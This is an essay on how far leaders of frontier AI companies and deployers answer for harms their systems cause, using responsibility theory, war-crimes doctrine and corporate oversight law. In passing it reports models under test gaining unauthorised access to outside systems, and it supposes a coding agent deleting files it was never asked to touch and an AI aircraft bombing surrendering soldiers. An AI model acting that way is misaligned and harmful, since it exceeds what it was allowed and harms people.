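# The responsibilities of people who lead or control powerful AI systems

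## What it means to be in charge of a powerful AI system

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and a few people in each have the final say over how to train them, when to release them and who can use them. Governments, armies and businesses that use the models have people with comparable power over how they use them. A leader is anyone who has or shares the final say over any of these decisions, whether as an executive, director or official.

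No leader can know everything about a frontier system or the organisation around it. Long before AI, philosophers, judges and students of government studied what responsibilities people take on when they accept such a position, and how others can hold them to account for things they could not fully know. They were mostly thinking of ships, hospitals, ministries and oil rigs.

### Who decides what

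The chief executive of a developer normally decides whether to spend the money and computing power that a new model needs. The head of research decides how to train it, what data to use and which abilities to aim for. Before release, someone has to decide which dangers to test for, how long the tests may take and which results would stop the launch. Leading developers write much of this down in a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for, what it does about them and who decides. The chief executive usually decides whether to release the model, though sometimes a board committee can delay it. Later decisions to restrict the model to certain customers, block certain uses or shut it down can matter as much.

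Directors seldom make these choices themselves, but they hire and dismiss the chief executive and can insist on hearing about risks. A controlling shareholder is even less directly involved, but has enough votes to choose the directors and so may still have final authority.

A deployer is a person or body outside the developer that puts an AI system to use. A hospital manager or a chief technology officer decides which tasks to give the system, what it can access and whether a person checks its work. A minister can buy a system for the state, license it or forbid it. A military commander decides whether to rely on one in an operation, and how much people should check its work when time is short. Each of these powers has limits. A deployer can stop using a model but usually cannot change how the developer trained it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot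 recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has let the public download.

### What "responsible" can mean

When a powerful AI system causes harm, people ask who was responsible, but the word has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson quotes in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As master of the ship, the captain was responsible for everyone aboard. He drank through his last voyage and lost the ship, so he was responsible for the wreck, although he always said the winter storms were responsible. Doctors thought he was sane and therefore responsible for his actions. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the lost lives and property. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths.

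Hart drew four senses of responsibility from the story. Role responsibility is the duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility is having brought something about, which a storm can do as well as a person. Liability responsibility is being open to punishment or to a claim for damages. Capacity responsibility is having the ordinary powers of understanding and self-control. Johnson explains that blameworthiness draws on the other senses. A person is typically to blame if they had the capacity to act well, did something wrong (such as neglecting a duty of their role) and thereby helped to cause the harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in. A driver who causes a crash by running a stop sign during a heart attack may not be to blame.

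*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) applies Hart's scheme to the people and institutions behind AI systems, leaving out capacity on the assumption that the people concerned have it. Someone can easily be responsible in one of the remaining senses but not in another. Suppose a chief executive approves a release after honest and thorough tests, and a criminal later uses the model in a way that nobody had foreseen. The approval was one cause of the harm, and the chief executive's role certainly carried responsibility for the release, but it is much less clear that the chief executive is to blame. Whether the company owes damages depends on the law. Under strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of fault, it might have to pay anyway, like a manufacturer whose product turns out to have a defect despite every precaution. An engineer who mistyped a setting may have caused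 a good deal of harm while holding a small role, and a director who joined the board the week before holds a large role without having caused any of it.

Writers disagree about how much causation matters. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats it as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's looser view that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or technological artifacts do without being responsible for it. For leaders this disagreement probably makes little practical difference, and the harder disputes are about blame, since anyone who funds a system, approves it or fails to stop it has usually contributed something to what it does.

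### Answering for an outcome

Later writers noticed a gap in Hart's list. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argued that Hart had put too much weight on blame and its consequences. For Gardner, responsibility at its most basic is the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons. A person can offer a justification (it was the right thing to do) or an excuse (it was not the right thing to do, but there was good reason for the fear or confusion that led to it). Gardner distinguishes both from explanations that treat the person as an object, such as "the wind blew me sideways." A leader who responds to a harm by describing how the model's training went wrong has explained the model, but has not given reasons for choosing to release it.

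Answerability is the duty to explain, justify and make amends for an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, gives the example of Ed, a builder contracted to finish a college dormitory by August 15. Ed plans sensibly, but an unlikely run of strikes, accidents and bad weather leaves the building far from finished. Although he did nothing wrong, he still owes the college an apology and an explanation, and depending on the contract he may have to accept less money.

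Ed's case works because the college can demand an answer and reduce the payment. Accountability adds this second party. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's study of European government, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can include fines, a veto over the actor's decisions, a call for resignation or a ruined public image. Scholars dispute whether accountability needs sanctions. Bovens thinks it needs the possibility of them, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

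Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency. A developer that publishes a report on a model's dangers has been transparent, but its chief executive is not yet accountable by Bovens's test, because no particular body has to read the report, ask about it or do anything if the answers are poor. The chief executive would be accountable to a regulator who received the same report and could question him or her about it and stop the release.

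Accountability also depends on who the forum is. Lechterman cites research on the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics can both be right because they have different forums in mind. Likewise, a chief executive can satisfy the board without answering in any forum to a stranger whom the model harms. Lechterman also cautions that accountability checks conduct against a standard but cannot supply that standard. People still disagree about how much risk is acceptable in frontier AI, so a forum may call an actor to account without an agreed standard for judging their conduct.

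### How taking a role creates duties

Leaders have a particular duty to keep a frontier model from doing harm that most people don't have. The simplest explanation is that they accepted a position in which other people count on them. Adams writes that a ship's captain has a responsibility to get the ship and those on board safely to their destination, and trying hard is not enough to fulfill it. Adams defends this standard, which can seem unfair because no captain controls the weather, by looking at what the person in charge gets in return. Ed, a contractor, chooses the subcontractors, the materials and the schedule, and every choice carries risks. Other people can tolerate his freedom to take those risks partly because he accepts some of the burden when they turn out badly. His subcontractors are responsible for some risks too, but his share is larger because only he can shape the whole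 project. He also stands to profit from the project.

Adams acknowledges that signing a contract does not prove that its terms are fair, and he leaves punishment out of his argument. People can also have responsibilities they never promised to take on. Drivers, for example, owe care to people they have never met, because driving is dangerous and society attaches responsibilities to it. This second source of responsibility may matter more for AI, since many of the people a model can harm have no contract with anyone who controls it.

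Courts have applied a narrower version of the same idea in negligence law. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a firm of public weighers had certified the weight of 905 bags of beans. The seller ordered and paid for the weighing, but the buyers relied on the certificate and overpaid by $1,261.26 because the beans weighed less than it stated. The buyers had no contract with the weighers, but they won because the weighers had taken on the task knowing that the buyers would act on the result. Judge Cardozo compared the weighers to a surgeon who sets a child's arm badly and is liable to the child even though the father pays. He wrote that even someone who acts for free may owe a duty of care "if he acts at all".

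The American Law Institute included a version of the rule in its 1964 summary of the law of torts, which the Kansas courts restate in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*. Someone who takes on a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property must use reasonable care. If they don't, they are liable for physical harm when the failure increased the risk or when the other person relied on the undertaking. *Negligence*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a telephone operator who did not pass on a fire alarm. The appeal court held that the telephone company had no duty to deliver such messages, but that if it had voluntarily taken on the job, it had to do it with reasonable care. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in its 1955 lighthouse case. The Coast Guard could choose whether to run a lighthouse at a certain place, but once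 it chose to run one, it had to take due care to keep the light working.

The legal duty is lighter than the captain's. The surgeon must operate with skill but does not guarantee that the arm will heal. The duty also depends on what someone undertook to do. A developer comes close to the pattern in these cases if it tells hospitals it has tested a model for a certain danger and they then skip their own tests. A developer that promised nothing falls outside this rule, though other rules may apply. The awkward result is that a public safety promise can bring more legal exposure than silence. In a large company, the undertaking is normally the company's, and whether the chief executive personally owes any of the duty is a separate question.

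### Why leaders do not fully know

The leader of a frontier AI organisation cannot know their system as well as Hart's captain could have known his ship, had he stayed sober, partly because of how the models work. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot simply read from those numbers why the model produces a given output. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research on the internal structure of models, said at the Vatican in May 2026 that his team kept finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling", as NDTV reported in *What Happens Inside AI's Mind Is "Mysterious, Unsettling"*. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the same admission among AI's creators more widely. Tests help, but they mainly show how a model behaves in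 situations that the testers thought to set up. Some philosophers infer that a machine may cause harm for which no human meets the usual conditions for blame, which they call a responsibility gap.

Even the best experts only partly understand a model's inner workings. Much else about a frontier system is known to someone, but not to the person who decides. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the "problem of many hands" in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extended the point to companies and how they are organised, noting that the people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems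 during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and that models under test gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It also noted a comparable disclosure by OpenAI.

Thompson rejects the idea that nobody is responsible when many people contribute to an outcome. He refutes an excuse familiar in AI, "If I don't do it, someone else will." If it cleared one person, it would clear each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. He concedes that the individual faults behind a disaster, even added together, can seem small compared with the damage. He proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's structure, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if they neglect it.

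The newest source of ignorance is the volume of work that AI agents do. Agents are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, and they can produce work faster than people can read it. This is clearest in software, where programmers traditionally have a colleague review each proposed change before adding it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes organisations where changes are proposed faster than people can review them, and quotes an instruction to agents from the company StrongDM that bans human review of code.

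*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a single company through records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer. They reached the target in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The load on each reviewer had doubled, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. The study found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, so the code may not have got worse. But human review weakened at least partly because of a leader's own instruction, and the measure that the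 chief technology officer chose counted the extra output without showing who, or what, was checking it.

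## Whether anyone can answer for a system they cannot predict

A leader whose model causes harm may say that nobody could have predicted it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this can be true of machines that learn, and he called the result a "responsibility gap."

### The learning rover

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can fairly blame someone for what a machine did only if that person knew enough about how it would behave and had enough control over it.
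2. When a machine learns from experience, neither its makers nor its operators have that knowledge and control.
3. So nobody can fairly take the blame for what such a machine does.

Matthias thinks people already apply the first premise to ordinary machines. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, its owner is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, people hold the manufacturer responsible. Similarly, by supplying a manual that describes what a machine will do, its manufacturer transfers control and much of the responsibility to the operator.

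To support the second premise, he first imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. He then imagines a rover that steers itself. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. This rover also falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and free of errors, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered after landing.

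Another of his examples is an elevator system that learns. Its maker might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted that it would strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designer cannot remove them all. Human supervision often doesn't help, because many of these machines are meant for places where no expert is available, or for decisions too fast for a person to follow.

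Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while in use. Developers normally fix a frontier model's weights before release, so they can test the version customers use. But an agent that keeps notes and reads web pages still acts on information its developer never saw, much as the rover did.

He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. He mostly treated moral blame and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Lawmakers can make someone pay for harm without proof of fault. They can also bar defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as California's AB 316 does.

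### The surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The system is working properly and has correctly identified the soldiers as surrendering, but it attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

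Sparrow doubts that the programmers are responsible for the weapon's choices. They may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns, its choices also depend on things they neither chose nor foresaw. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. He thinks punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. That leaves the officer who sent it out. Armies already hold officers responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because they accepted that risk when they ordered the gun to fire. Sparrow grants that this may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he thinks it is unfair to punish the officer once the weapon really chooses its own targets.

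Unlike Matthias, Sparrow thinks people should refuse to use such machines, at least in war. He argues that someone must be responsible for each death in a just war, because we owe even an enemy that much respect, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible fails this test. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on an AI system to tell friend from enemy.

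Much depends on what it means for a machine to "really" choose, and Sparrow admits that he cannot settle this. The artillery comparison probably suits today's frontier models better than his imagined aircraft does. A developer cannot predict every output, but people do not have to decide whether a model has a will of its own before asking whether it was too risky to release. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the more pressing danger is that commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement, especially when they fear that a rival will get ahead if they hesitate.

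### Four kinds of gap

Both arguments are mainly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI can weaken four kinds of responsibility, of which blame is only one.

A culpability gap exists when people together cause a harm they could have avoided, but each has a good excuse. For example, a crash of a partly automated car might involve the driver, the carmaker, two software companies and the agency that set the standards, and perhaps none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone.

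A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their decisions to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.

The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe explanations to the kind of forum Bovens described. When a public agency automates its decisions, much of the discretion caseworkers once had passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that the public cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors for some US states who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocated welfare benefits.

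The active responsibility gap can exist before anything has gone wrong. People who build or use AI may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may know it but lack the skill or will to do it. For example, a manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern.

An excuse that clears a leader of blame may not release them from the other demands. A chief executive who could not have predicted what a model did may be blameless for the harm and still owe the public an explanation of why the company released it. Leaders can probably do the most about the active responsibility gap, because they decide what their staff are trained to look for and how much time the staff have to look.

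Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that learning machines created the culpability gap. Bureaucracies and corporations had long produced such gaps through the problem of many hands, and AI makes them worse. They call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists. They also criticize Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that people accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that whether anyone can set such a standard of care for AI is itself in dispute. The reply is fair, but it weakens the leader's excuse. Someone who releases a powerful system before anybody knows what adequate care would be has taken a risk, and others can judge whether that risk was reasonable.

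### Blame for an earlier choice

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been unable to brake in time. People blame the driver anyway, because of the earlier decision to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacks control or knowledge at the time of the harm can still be to blame if that lack resulted from an earlier choice. If tracing works for AI, Matthias looked for control at the wrong time. An executive cannot steer the model when it causes the harm, but could have decided earlier not to build it, to test it for longer or to keep it off the market.

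Matthias comes close to this reply in two footnotes. In one, he allows that the elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly warning of the dangers. In the other, he accepts that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but says this does not help settle responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular one will.

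The second footnote looks like the weakest point in his argument. The drunk driver has only statistical knowledge too. Most drunk journeys end without a crash, and the driver cannot know in advance where one will happen or who will be crossing the road. Knowing that drunk driving tends to cause crashes is enough to make the driver responsible.

Suppose tests show that a coding agent occasionally deletes files it was never asked to touch. The chief executive releases it without a fix, and months later it wipes a hospital's appointment records. Nobody could have predicted the hospital or the day, but the tests had shown that harm of this kind was likely, so it seems right to trace the blame to the release. The case is harder if the agent harms the hospital in a way that no test or earlier incident had suggested. A harm should count as foreseeable only if it could have been described specifically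 enough for a careful leader to act on, for instance by restricting what the agent could delete. If a description as loose as "something will go wrong" were enough, people could be blamed for any harm that followed a release, or even for any accident while driving carefully.

Even then, tracing leads to blame only if the earlier choice was bad. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers knew it would wrongly tell some healthy people that they had cancer, and accepted this so that it would miss very few real cases. He says they are not to blame for the false alarms. That seems right, but they are blameless because they had a good reason to accept the errors, not because they couldn't predict them.

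Goetze (2022) points out in *Mind the Gap* that tracing can also run into the problem of many hands. This is a bigger obstacle to blaming a programmer than to blaming the person who had the final say on release. Goetze also describes a dispute about how much the person must have known. Michael Zimmerman thinks people are to blame for an act done in ignorance only if it traces back to something they did knowing it was wrong. George Sher thinks they can also be to blame if the ignorance comes from their own beliefs and dispositions. On Zimmerman's view, a leader who never thought about the dangers might escape all blame, which is hard to accept. The military doctrine of command responsibility is stricter, because it can hold commanders responsible for crimes they should have known about.

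Johannes Himmelreich rejects the responsibility gap without relying on tracing. He argues, as Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, that a commander who cannot control whether an autonomous weapon does a certain harm still controls the risk of that harm. The argument applies only if the commander could have held the weapon back and would have avoided the risk by doing so. A chief executive who can refuse to release a system is usually in that position. But Himmelreich deals only with control and leaves aside what the commander knew, so he answers only half of Matthias's first premise.

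Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that no single gap opens up, because our practices of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible. We demand explanations from people as well as blaming them, and we can adjust our demands as technology changes. Oimann and Tollon read Tigard as following Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people are responsible because of these practices, which involve attitudes such as resentment. The usual objection is that small children would not become blameworthy even if most people started blaming them. Defenders answer that a response must also fit its target. But that seems to bring back the original question, because we still have to decide whether blame fits a leader who could not have known what the system would do.

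### Accepting blame in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if nothing else connected that person to the harm. A commander would have to accept this to get the post. They compare it to a patient who consents to an operation and so takes on some of its risks, and to ordinary jobs, which bring duties that people would not otherwise have. The idea is appealing for AI companies because anyone who wanted the pay and prestige of running one would also have to accept the blame for what its models do.

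The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blaming people means judging that they did something wrong without justification or excuse, and that their agreement cannot make this judgement true. Someone who confesses to a theft to protect a friend does not become a thief. Kiener concludes that the agreement achieves nothing, because others can blame a commander who was at fault without it, and blaming one who was not at fault is still mistaken. He thinks the same applies to criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender as well as imposing a penalty.

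Kiener notes that strict liability in criminal law, which allows punishment without proof of fault, mostly covers minor offences that carry little stigma. This makes it a poor model for war crimes. If commanders must accept responsibility for everything when they take the post, they do so before they can know what they will have to answer for. Letting them decide case by case would be fairer, but they could then refuse and leave the responsibility gap open.

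One of Kiener's objections is weaker against chief executives. Strict liability normally puts the cost of a dangerous activity on those who benefit most from it, and Kiener points out that a commander does not benefit in this way. A founder with a large shareholding may well do so. That is a reason for the founder to bear some of the cost, as Adams's builder did when bad luck delayed the dormitory. But it does not show that the founder did anything wrong, so a blank check makes more sense as a promise to pay than as an advance admission of fault.

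### Answering without blame

Kiener thinks people can take on answerability at will, because it consists of duties, such as explaining and apologising, and does not depend on a verdict about what they did. People already create duties for themselves by making promises. Kiener draws on David Owens, who argues that it is good for people to have some authority over what others owe them, and that a promise gives them this authority. A person harmed by an AI system has a similar interest in being owed an answer, and in being free to insist on it or let the matter drop. Taking responsibility serves that interest, and someone can do it before or after the harm.

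This option is open only to people who helped to develop or use the system. A stranger's apology would mean little to the victims and might distract from the people who should answer for the harm. Taking responsibility means more when people were closer to the harm and contributed more to it. Kiener thinks they may even have a duty to take responsibility if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so.

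The obvious weakness is that a leader can keep quiet. Kiener accepts this and suggests making answerability a condition of certain posts. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, but the officeholder would accept a duty to respond and could still be innocent. Another objection is that the victims' needs may create the duty by themselves, so nobody has to take it on. Kiener replies that strongly wanting to be owed something does not create an obligation, just as a man's strong wish that his neighbour be obliged to paint his house gives him no claim on the neighbour. And when many people contributed to a system, a volunteer gives the victims a particular person to turn to. Kiener has since argued that AI harms tend to leave many people responsible rather than nobody, which makes this last point more important.

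Leaders can fulfil the duty even when a model is opaque, because they can still say what the tests showed and whose warnings the company overruled. A chief executive who tells reporters "I take full responsibility" and then refuses all questions either has not taken responsibility in Kiener's sense or has accepted a duty and immediately broken it.

Goetze arrives at similar duties without requiring anyone to volunteer. If a child angrily pours gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they did nothing wrong. We would think less of them if they only scolded the child, as a stranger might. Bernard Williams's truck driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, also has a different relation to the harm than a bystander does. Goetze calls this relation "moral entanglement", and it holds when it is unclear how far a person's own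 agency extends into what someone or something else did. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the rewards and judge when the training has succeeded. When a system does harm, they may have to apologise, explain, compensate the victims and change the system. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, Goetze applies this to a system that decides on loans. The developers and the lender's staff should both be ready to explain its decisions, and if nobody can explain them, they should replace the system.

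This theory can apply even to a leader who would rather say nothing. Goetze gives most of the duty to computing professionals, who are best placed to anticipate and correct problems, but allows that a senior leader who insists on deploying an unreliable system against technical staff's warnings may be a better person to hold responsible. Goetze's account of the duty's strength seems less convincing. It ties that strength to how central the connection is to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens owe for their state. In a company, this would mean a founder who lives for the product owes more than a hired chief executive who treats the work as just a job, even if both have the same power over the product's release. Kiener measures the duty by a person's closeness to the harm and contribution to it, which suits leaders better.

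### Scapegoats, and gaps worth keeping

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, and he counts them among the advantages of autonomous machines. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. When a hospital has too few ventilators, for example, whoever decides which patients get one has to live with that decision. Letting a machine decide could lift that burden. This is plausible for the doctor at the bedside, but less so for the manager who bought the system. That manager also decided, or let someone else decide, which patients it would favour, and so made the tragic choice earlier and out of the patients' sight.

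Oimann and Tollon describe Danaher's earlier idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no suitable target exists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share his concern that this desire can lead people to look for a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one possible result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised, and they received much of the blame.

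The idea does not fit most chief executives, who may know little about what a model will do but can order more tests, hire more people to check its work or refuse to release it. It better fits the overloaded code reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. If one of them approved a change without checking it carefully and it caused a serious failure, the records would probably show the reviewer's name beside the change.

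A chief executive could still end up in a crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little power to prevent, for instance by taking over just after a predecessor released a dangerous model, or by fronting a company in which a controlling shareholder makes the real decisions. A company could also create a crumple zone deliberately, by naming a safety officer as responsible for every release without giving that officer the power to block any. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal is open to this abuse if the person who accepts responsibility in advance has high standing but no real say over the system.

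## The view that leaders must answer for what they should have known

The most likely excuse for the leader of an AI company is ignorance, because much of what staff know never reaches the top. Many lawyers would accept this excuse only from a leader who took proper steps to find out. On this view, a chief executive must ask what the tests found, give staff a way to report bad news and act on warnings, but does not have to know everything about a model.

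The main argument for the view is that leaders have much control over what they know. They decide who comes to the meeting before a release, which results staff must bring and what happens to people who ask for a delay. If ignorance always excused leaders, their safest course would be to hear as little as possible. In *Exploring justice in extreme cases*, a study of international criminal law, Robinson (2020) compares two military commanders. One insists on proper reports, learns that her troops are likely to commit crimes, and goes ahead hoping they won't. The other cares so little about civilians that she never sets up a reporting system, so she hears nothing. The second commander seems at least as bad as the first, even though people normally think it is worse to know about a danger than not to know. Robinson concludes that we must ask why a commander did not know.

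Even Michael Zimmerman, who excuses ignorance unless it results from something the person knew was wrong, could probably blame the second commander. Armies tell their officers to ask for reports, so an officer who never asks has normally chosen to neglect a duty she knew about. This is a good reason to spell out what AI executives have to find out, since an executive who knows about the duty cannot easily neglect it innocently.

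### Commanders and their troops

The best-known case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's army in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. His troops murdered, tortured and raped huge numbers of civilians, many of them in Manila. Yamashita said that he had neither ordered the crimes nor known about them, and that the American attack had cut him off from many of his units. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops, and the US Army hanged him the following February.

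The U.S. Supreme Court had refused to intervene in Yamashita's case. The majority held that the law of war requires commanders to take measures that are within their power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with knowing about the crimes, and that American forces had done their best to destroy his communications and were now condemning him for losing control. The commission that tried him never said clearly whether it thought he had known, but it stressed how widespread the crimes were and how little he had done to discover and stop them. If Murphy was right about the communications, the case is a poor model for a fair standard, because a commander should not be blamed for failing to discover what he had no means of finding out.

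Most courts that tried other commanders after the war held that they could not plead ignorance if it came from a serious failure to inquire. Judges at the later UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda worried that this came close to punishing people without fault, so they required that alarming information had at least been available to the commander. Robinson thinks this test is both too lenient and too strict. A commander who ordered her staff never to report crimes to her could go free, though Robinson compares her to a pilot who never switches on the warning lights. A commander whose office received a report during a battle might be found guilty even though she had no time to read it.

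In Robinson's account, "should have known" requires only that commanders make an effort to find out, whether or not they succeed. The prosecution must show that they would have found out if they had tried. The failure to try must also be gross, so an officer who has just taken over a unit with poor reporting is not guilty merely because she has not fixed the reporting yet.

The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška objected that it is wrong to associate a superior with murderers and torturers for negligently failing to realise what they were about to do. Robinson replies that the law treats the commander as someone who helped the crimes happen, and that helpers do not have to share the criminal's intention. Robinson accepts that this reply works only if the commander's neglect made the crimes more likely.

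*Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* compares the tests for military commanders and civilian superiors in Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A military commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if he or she knew about them or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". A civilian superior is responsible only if he or she knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. Either is responsible only if he or she also had control over the subordinates and failed to take reasonable measures.

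Neither test applies directly to a company that releases a harmful model. The court tries people for genocide, war crimes and a few other grave offences, and a model is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. But the tests are a useful guide to how much we should expect an executive to find out. Robinson suggests that the more lenient test may be fair to most civilian leaders, because they do not train people for violence, wear down their inhibitions or control them through military discipline. AI executives do not do these things to their staff either.

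The military test seems to fit the chief executive of a frontier developer better than the civilian test does. The executive knows that the product may be very dangerous, has often said so in public, and can order any test or see any report in the company. Under the civilian test, an executive could avoid blame by making sure never to receive clear information. That test is better suited to a minister, who mostly depends on what the company chooses to tell the government. For now, though, the military test is fairer as a ground for dismissal or damages than for a criminal conviction, because commanders know from long experience which crimes to look for, whereas people still disagree about what adequate care with a frontier model would be.

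In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks writes that a commander who knows an AI weapon has mistaken a school for a command post, and sends it out again, can be criminally responsible for the next mistake. But commanders often cannot judge what a system might do, particularly if it keeps learning new targets after its official review, and other people have already decided how much unpredictability to accept. Jenks discusses a proposal to prosecute the people who tested the weapon if they knew or should have known about such a danger and did nothing to limit it. Nobody would be criminally liable the first time a system did something that could not reasonably have been foreseen. Applied to commercial AI, the proposal would hold the developer's leaders more responsible than a hospital manager who bought the system, because the developer ran the tests.

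### Directors and officers

Company law has a similar duty, but it is much harder to enforce. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, and Delaware judges have developed a duty of oversight that requires directors to set up ways of learning about serious risks and to act on warnings. The duty goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for informing the people in charge. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions and paid $50 million in penalties. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting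 system, even though that system had failed.

Directors can breach the duty by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by having one but consciously ignoring its warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) is a clear example of the first. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings about food safety, but the board had no committee for it, no regular process for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings to the directors. The court allowed the claim to go ahead, stressing that a company with a single product depends on customers trusting that it is safe. Judges could reason in much the same way about a frontier developer whose board never discussed the dangers of its models.

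In 2021 the state's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about company law, let shareholders pursue claims against Boeing's directors for both kinds of breach. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

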